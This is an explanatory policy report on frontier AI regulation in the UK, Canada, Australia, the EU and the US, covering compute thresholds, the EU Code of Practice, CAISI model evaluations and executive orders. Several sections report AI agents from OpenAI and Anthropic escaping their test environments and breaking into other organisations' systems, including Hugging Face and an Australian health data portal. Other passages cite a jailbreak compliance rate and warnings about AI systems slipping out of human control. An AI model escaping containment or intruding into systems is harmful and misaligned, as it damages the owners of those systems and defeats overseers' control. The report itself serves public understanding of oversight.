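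Two months earlier, a second parliamentary committee had called for a law, mainly because of harms that people already suffer, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the fact that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee also found that regulators have no powers to test AI systems before release or block releases that pose unacceptable risks.

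### The government looks to the G20

By convention, the government has two months to respond to a select committee's report, so it has until mid-January 2027 to respond to *Guardrails for growth*.

On 30 November, Burnham told another committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from UK AISI, which had concluded that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

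Burnham's main response is to seek an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", at the G20 summit in November 2027, when Britain leads the group. It would set four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI that benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). None of this obliges developers to do anything. As of 1 December, the government had still not committed to new AI laws, according to Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).

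An international agreement could reach American and Chinese developers in a way that a British law could not, so Burnham has a reasonable case for seeking one. But it needs the consent of President Trump, who has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The MPs' paper *Guardrails for growth* also supports a global agreement, but insists that pursuing one must not delay safeguards at home. Britain has kept its promise to test frontier models, at least when companies cooperate, but its promise of binding rules for them has remained only a public statement since 2024.

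### Canada's bill runs out of time

Canada started earlier than Britain. In June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias. If a system created a serious risk of imminent harm, a minister could have ordered the company to stop using or offering it. British MPs were still asking for a similar power four years later. For the worst offences, fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

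Critics had strong objections to the bill because it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies and citizens couldn't tell which systems it would cover. It also gave enforcement to the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry. In late 2023, the government proposed amendments that named high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems, but the bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025. Parliament's session ended that day, and the bill lapsed.

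That left Canada with its voluntary code for advanced generative AI, introduced in September 2023 to cover the period before the law took effect. Signatories promise to assess risks, red-team their systems and, for systems open to the public, get outside audits before release. Early signatories included Canadian firms such as Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus. The code has no penalties, and without the Act, no binding rules are set to follow it.

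Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, under Prime Minister Mark Carney. He said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited from AI. He did not plan to bring back the Act in its old form. His priorities were new privacy legislation and a national AI strategy, and in September 2025 he appointed a task force to advise on the strategy. Canada had founded an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Its researchers can study models, but without a law like the one that lapsed, they can't make a developer act on what they find.

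### Australia changes course twice

In September 2024, Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test their models before release, monitor them afterwards, keep records and show through a formal assessment that they complied. The government had not decided whether to amend existing laws or pass a new AI act. Meanwhile, it published a voluntary standard with almost the same guardrails.

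The Australian government set the mandatory guardrails aside in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Tim Ayres, who had replaced Husic, argued that existing laws, most of which apply regardless of the technology used, were a strong enough basis for dealing with AI. Regulators would handle harms in their own fields, and a new AI Safety Institute would look for gaps. Economic concerns also influenced the decision. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked where existing law fell short. It expected AI to add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and feared that heavy regulation would reduce that gain.

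In September 2026, officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files. Breaking into a computer system was already a crime in Australia, but criminal law gives officials no chance to examine an agent before its developer deploys it.

On 10 November, about seven weeks after the disclosure, the government announced mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce the rules, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The plan is narrower than Husic's, which also covered high-risk uses such as hiring, but it is more specific about who checks the work of frontier model developers.

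A parliamentary committee then filled in some of the details in a report with 46 recommendations. The committee wants evaluators inside AI labs to have "employee-like access" to systems and activities, so they can spot problems well before a model is ready for release. It also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory incident reports to penalise the company that made them, though regulators could still investigate independently. This should make companies more willing to report honestly, but it could also make some breaches harder to punish.

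The recommendations don't change the law, and the government's own proposals still have to go through the legislative process. Getting access to models trained overseas may be the hardest part. The committee suggests that developers could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Each country wouldn't need a full testing programme of its own, but Australia would rely on partners such as UK AISI, whose access to new models came into doubt in September because of a request from the White House.

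## The European Union's duties for AI models before and after release

While Britain and Australia were still discussing laws in 2026, the European Union (EU) already had binding duties for makers of general-purpose models. These duties come from the AI Act of 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2025. They apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office.

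### Basic duties and systemic risk

According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every maker of a general-purpose model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties help customers and copyright holders, but a company could fulfil all four even if its model could plan a cyberattack.

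Some duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. Developers must test these models, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attackers. Developers who release a model under an open licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

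The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model that took less computation but is just as capable.

### How the EU's compute threshold compares with others

A developer can estimate a model's training computation with a simple formula:

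training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024:

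6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of the 10^26 threshold in several other rules. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

| Rule | Threshold | Does it cover the example model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Yes, unless the developer shows that it is an exception |
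| Biden's reporting duty (revoked in 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | No |
| South Korea's safety duty | 10^26 and two other conditions | No |
| Trump's order of June 2026 | A classified level of hacking ability | Only if it passes that level |

The gap between 10^25 and 10^26 operations proved important. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. As the forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes the later stages of training, and many of the models used considerably less. Since Kaplan said "most", Anthropic's largest models may still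 exceed 10^26.

A rule that starts at 10^26 therefore misses many of the models lawmakers had in mind. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point and said relying on this threshold had already left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the advice more credible, although Anthropic already faces the same threshold in Europe.

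The EU's threshold will also become outdated. If developers learned to reach the same abilities with a third of the computation each year, matching the example model would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. The two-year figure is below the threshold, so the Commission would have to notice such a model and add it individually.

Other measurements made during training have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on that measure but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities, at 137 against 149. A limit based on loss alone would have caught the weaker model first. Kaplan would rather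 combine tests of finished models with other checks, such as how much of the development of new systems AI does itself.

However, tests of finished models come late. The AI Act mostly uses a compute threshold to determine early who has to notify the authorities and run tests, although the threshold can't be used to identify which models are dangerous.

### The Code of Practice step by step

The Act describes the duties in general terms. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, but this is not conclusive proof. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

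Suppose the developer of the example model decides on 1 September 2026 to train it and plans to release it on 1 March 2027. The developer can immediately calculate that training will take more than 10^25 operations, so the Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks.

The company next writes a safety framework. For each systemic risk, the framework normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the company's model has not reached. For hacking, a low tier might be the ability to find known flaws in old software, and a higher tier the ability to break into a well-defended network without help. The framework outlines the safeguards that each tier requires. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which gives officials some warning.

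Before release, the company must complete a full risk assessment, which always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each one, the company writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error because, for example, the tests may not have shown the model's full abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

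The companies made a similar promise in Seoul. Under the Code they also set the limit themselves, but they have to justify it to an authority that can question and fine them. The science behind the assessment is also unfinished. Marta Ziosi, who was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature. They note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

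Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the model's written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and it can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

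The company then explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office. The report has to include the results of every relevant test, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection makes it harder to show officials only the model's best behaviour. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

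| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after the company knows the model will pass 10^25 | 15 September 2026 |
| Adopt the safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 13 October 2026 |
| Send the framework to the AI Office | Five business days later | 20 October 2026 |
| Finish the risk assessment and outside evaluation | Before release | By 28 February 2027 |
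| Send the model report | By the day of release | 1 March 2027 |
| Report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after learning that the model was involved | If the company learns of a cyberattack on 10 May, 15 May 2027 |

A company has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

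Most of these steps come before release, but none requires the AI Office's approval. In the example, the developer can send its report on the morning of 1 March and open the model to customers that afternoon, before any official has read it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. A Chinese company, by contrast, needs a filing number before it can lawfully launch a chatbot that falls under the filing rules.

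The European procedure still gives officials useful information and a report by a fixed date. They would have known about the example model for more than five months and had the company's own standards for judging it for more than four. The Code allows a delay of about three weeks at most, compared with the 34 days Google took for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public has no such guarantee, because companies have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Code sets no deadline for publication.

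### Who signed, and what the critics wanted

Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, and the Commission says that companies that haven't signed the Code must show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

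Meta's complaint is hard to reconcile with what companies had already published about their own practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the published policies of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters took much of the Code from existing practice, although the passages don't prove that the companies did what they had written, and a company may reasonably worry more about a promise once a regulator can enforce it.

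In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in important parts of the AI Act. They considered the rules unclear and a threat to European competitiveness. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause.

Civil society groups mostly thought the Code was too weak. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, objected that the AI Office would receive important information only after a model was on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has responded to criticism that the rules cannot keep up with AI by pointing out that they cover a model's whole life cycle and that a scientific panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office. This only partly answers The Future Society's objection. Officials can act against a dangerous model after its release, but that may be too late if the model is open-weight.

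### The postponement for high-risk systems

Within months, the Commission changed its position on a pause and, in November 2025, proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start. These duties cover AI in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices.

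The duties for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. That is a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products. The law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it added new prohibitions, including one on "nudification" apps.

The amendments were meant to reduce the burden on companies and deal with acknowledged problems in applying the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main problem was that the technical standards companies needed were late. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had attacked the Commission's plans to loosen its digital laws as a historic rollback of people's rights. The Commission replied that it was simplifying the rules without lowering protection.

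The Commission's argument about the standards was reasonable, since a company can't easily follow a rule whose details don't exist yet. But the claim about protection is doubtful for the period of the delay. If a faulty system rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still use older laws on discrimination and data protection, but the system's maker will not yet have had to meet the AI Act's requirements for testing and human oversight.

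### Powers and fines since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum often cited in news reports applies to banned uses of AI. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but developers replace their leading models so often that this extension makes little difference for the most advanced ones.

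The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor discussed compliance informally with the office. Publishing a summary is one of the Act's simplest duties, so this is a poor record after a full year.

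The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, and its preamble allows either internal or independent testing. Virkkunen has nonetheless described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code has a firmer requirement for outside testing, but not every company has signed it.

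### Agents that left their test environments

The first serious dispute over these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. At the end of July, Commission officials said that both companies had informed the Commission before making the incidents public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

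The two companies also volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies a second set of questions, about how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident won't help much with incidents it never notices.

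On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a strong legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. The exemption makes sense because developers need to be able to study dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without breaking the law each time they find some.

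According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official conceded that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said that the Act does apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the escapes could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

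The first argument fits the purpose of the exemption, since an agent inside another company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. The Act also excludes tests in real-world conditions from the exemption, although its drafters had planned tests in mind, not escapes. The second argument is harder to make because it depends on the Act regulating the internal research itself. The Code, which both companies signed, gives this argument some support because it commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. However, the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

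Much may depend on which models were involved, which is one of the things the Commission wants to know. If a model was already on sale in Europe, its developer could hardly claim that the tests took place before it went on the market. If the model was not yet on sale and the companies' reading of the exemption prevails, the Commission will have little power over a model in the months before release, when its developer knows least about what it can do.

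## US policy from January 2025 to May 2026

The US government dropped safety before release as a stated aim while the European Union was phasing in its duties for developers. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump used the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) to make it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safe" appears in the new order only in the title of Biden's order. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for the new policy.

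The order did not end testing, because the administration kept the US AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A new name and a narrower job

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security".

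CAISI would continue much of the earlier work, signing voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples leave out models that evade human control, which Biden's reporting requirement had covered. That risk was much easier to call speculative in 2025 than after the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments.

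Lutnick also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This role is in tension with neutral testing, because a body that defends American developers abroad may be tempted to test them too leniently at home.

On 23 July, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), much of which is about cutting regulation, building infrastructure and exporting American AI. It also told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The White House reasoned that American models were ahead, so foreign adversaries would soon have any dangerous capabilities found in them. The plan also told CAISI to look for backdoors in foreign models.

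The plan set no deadline for these evaluations and no consequence for a bad result. It was stricter about synthetic DNA. Laboratories with federal research funding would have to buy it from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House proposed no such enforcement for AI models that might help someone design a pathogen.

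### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release and study them afterwards. That brought the number of developers with such agreements to five. CAISI had already renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

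Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing probably matters most for weapons, since officials can't ask a model secret questions about a nuclear device on a company's ordinary servers.

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not list them, so outsiders can't tell how many took place before release, how long the testers had, or whether any developer fixed a problem as a result. Three of the few reports it had published by then cover Chinese developers' models: one on several DeepSeek models, one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (evaluated in November 2025), and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The American public has learned more from CAISI about Chinese models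 than about American ones, though there are good reasons not to disclose how well an unreleased model can hack.

CAISI also has no basis in statute. Lutnick restructured it himself (House Science Committee, 2026), and a future secretary could restructure it again or close it. It cannot issue regulations, according to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*.

### How CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro

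According to DeepSeek's own figures, its open-weight model V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) committed to its set of tests in advance and ran the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check its setup. The table shows the share of tasks solved on six of the nine benchmarks.

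| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering, unpublished test (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, unpublished test (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
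| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine such results, CAISI adapted a method that psychologists use to score exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, weighting each field equally, and put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

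The eight-month gap is a rough figure and depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but fell well behind on the two unpublished tests and on hacking. The unpublished tests are probably better evidence, because models may do better on public questions they have seen in training. But there were only two unpublished tests, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

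CAISI's duty to promote American AI is a reason to check its work for bias. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The V4 report doesn't fully fit that message, because it found DeepSeek cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The earlier evaluation also tested safeguards, which the V4 report did not. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, the estimate of the lag may be more useful than these results to the people who defend hospitals and power grids. If the estimate holds, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model could be in a freely downloadable one within a year.

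### The binding rules came from the states

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 after the tech industry objected, but he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

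These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, limits and safety assessments, but no official has to approve the release. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries give California some information about the period before release, in which the European Commission's powers are in doubt. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

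New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and is similar, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

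An audit would fill the largest gap in California's law, SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their own frameworks and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The public will also learn little about incidents, because the state's first report on them is due in 2027 and will not name the models involved, according to Johnson (2025).

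*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more sympathetic to SB 53 and treats it mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, while the state checks what they say. This approach is sensible because lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait.

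But a year after the law passed, the Carnegie report was still advising California on basic choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also concluded that the state needs stronger evaluation and more complete information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

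California took its biggest legal action over AI safety so far in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rely on laws that were not written for AI. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

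Newsom has since proposed going much further. Under recommendations he published on 18 November, the state would set safety standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown of a model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature has not yet voted on the recommendations.

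### Washington tries to override the states

The Trump administration and much of the tech industry wanted one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point is fair for AI rules in general but has little force against SB 53, which applies only to developers that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

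In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December, Trump instead issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. He also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund.

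A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to win in court to overturn one. But the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a state change its law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. According to the privacy group EPIC, the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

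In March 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress to pass a law based on its legislative framework for AI. States could keep general laws against fraud and child abuse and set rules for their own use of AI, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's illegal use of their models. The framework would probably have displaced most of SB 53, and it offered little to replace it. Congress would not create a new rulemaking body for AI, but would make sure that security agencies had the expertise to understand frontier models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had already called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

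The main House bill offers more in return for limiting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also bar states for three years from imposing their own new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than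 that.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Trump could veto the revised bill. SB 53 was still in force after more than a year of federal pressure.

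### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. No American law required this. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its risk assessment, but the state can't make it hold a model back. The federal government had no rule written for the general sale of such a model.

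Federal policy changed quickly afterwards. In March, the White House had asked Congress for little on frontier risks beyond expertise in the security agencies. By early May, CAISI was working with five developers, up from two, and could test their models in classified settings. Its director, Chris Fall, spoke of "a critical moment". On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to arrange early government access to the models most capable of hacking.

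The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was a large part of the reason for the change, although CAISI's announcement does not mention it and the 2025 action plan had already called for such evaluations. The change fell short of a return to Biden's policy, and officials still opposed mandatory licences and new regulators. But it is hard to treat a model that can break into government computers as a question of excessive regulation, and the administration now had its own reason to see such models early, since it could then repair its systems before someone attacked them.

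## US pre-release review and the White House Accord, June to December 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine the models most capable of hacking before releasing them to other partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two new models, and their developer shut them down worldwide. The order's review was voluntary, but after the restrictions, developers had to consider what might happen if they declined it.

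### What section 3 of the order sets up

In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model passes the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The framework then gives developers three options:

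1. **Ask.** A developer can find out whether a model it is still developing counts as covered.
2. **Share.** It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
3. **Choose partners.** The developer and the government can select those trusted partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

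A developer can decline to take part or withdraw at any point. The section does not set out what should happen if a model does badly, and it gives officials no power to delay a release. It also covers only hacking. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI can test for such dangers under its own voluntary agreements.

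CAISI has no central role in the new process, and the Commerce Department only advises, through NIST. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* links this to reports that officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to take the lead. The NSA knows a lot about hacking but publishes little, so the public will probably learn less from these tests than it did from the joint British and American tests of 2024.

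The last clause of section 3 rules out mandatory licensing, but only under that section. Section 5 leaves intact all agency powers under other laws.

### How 90 days became 30

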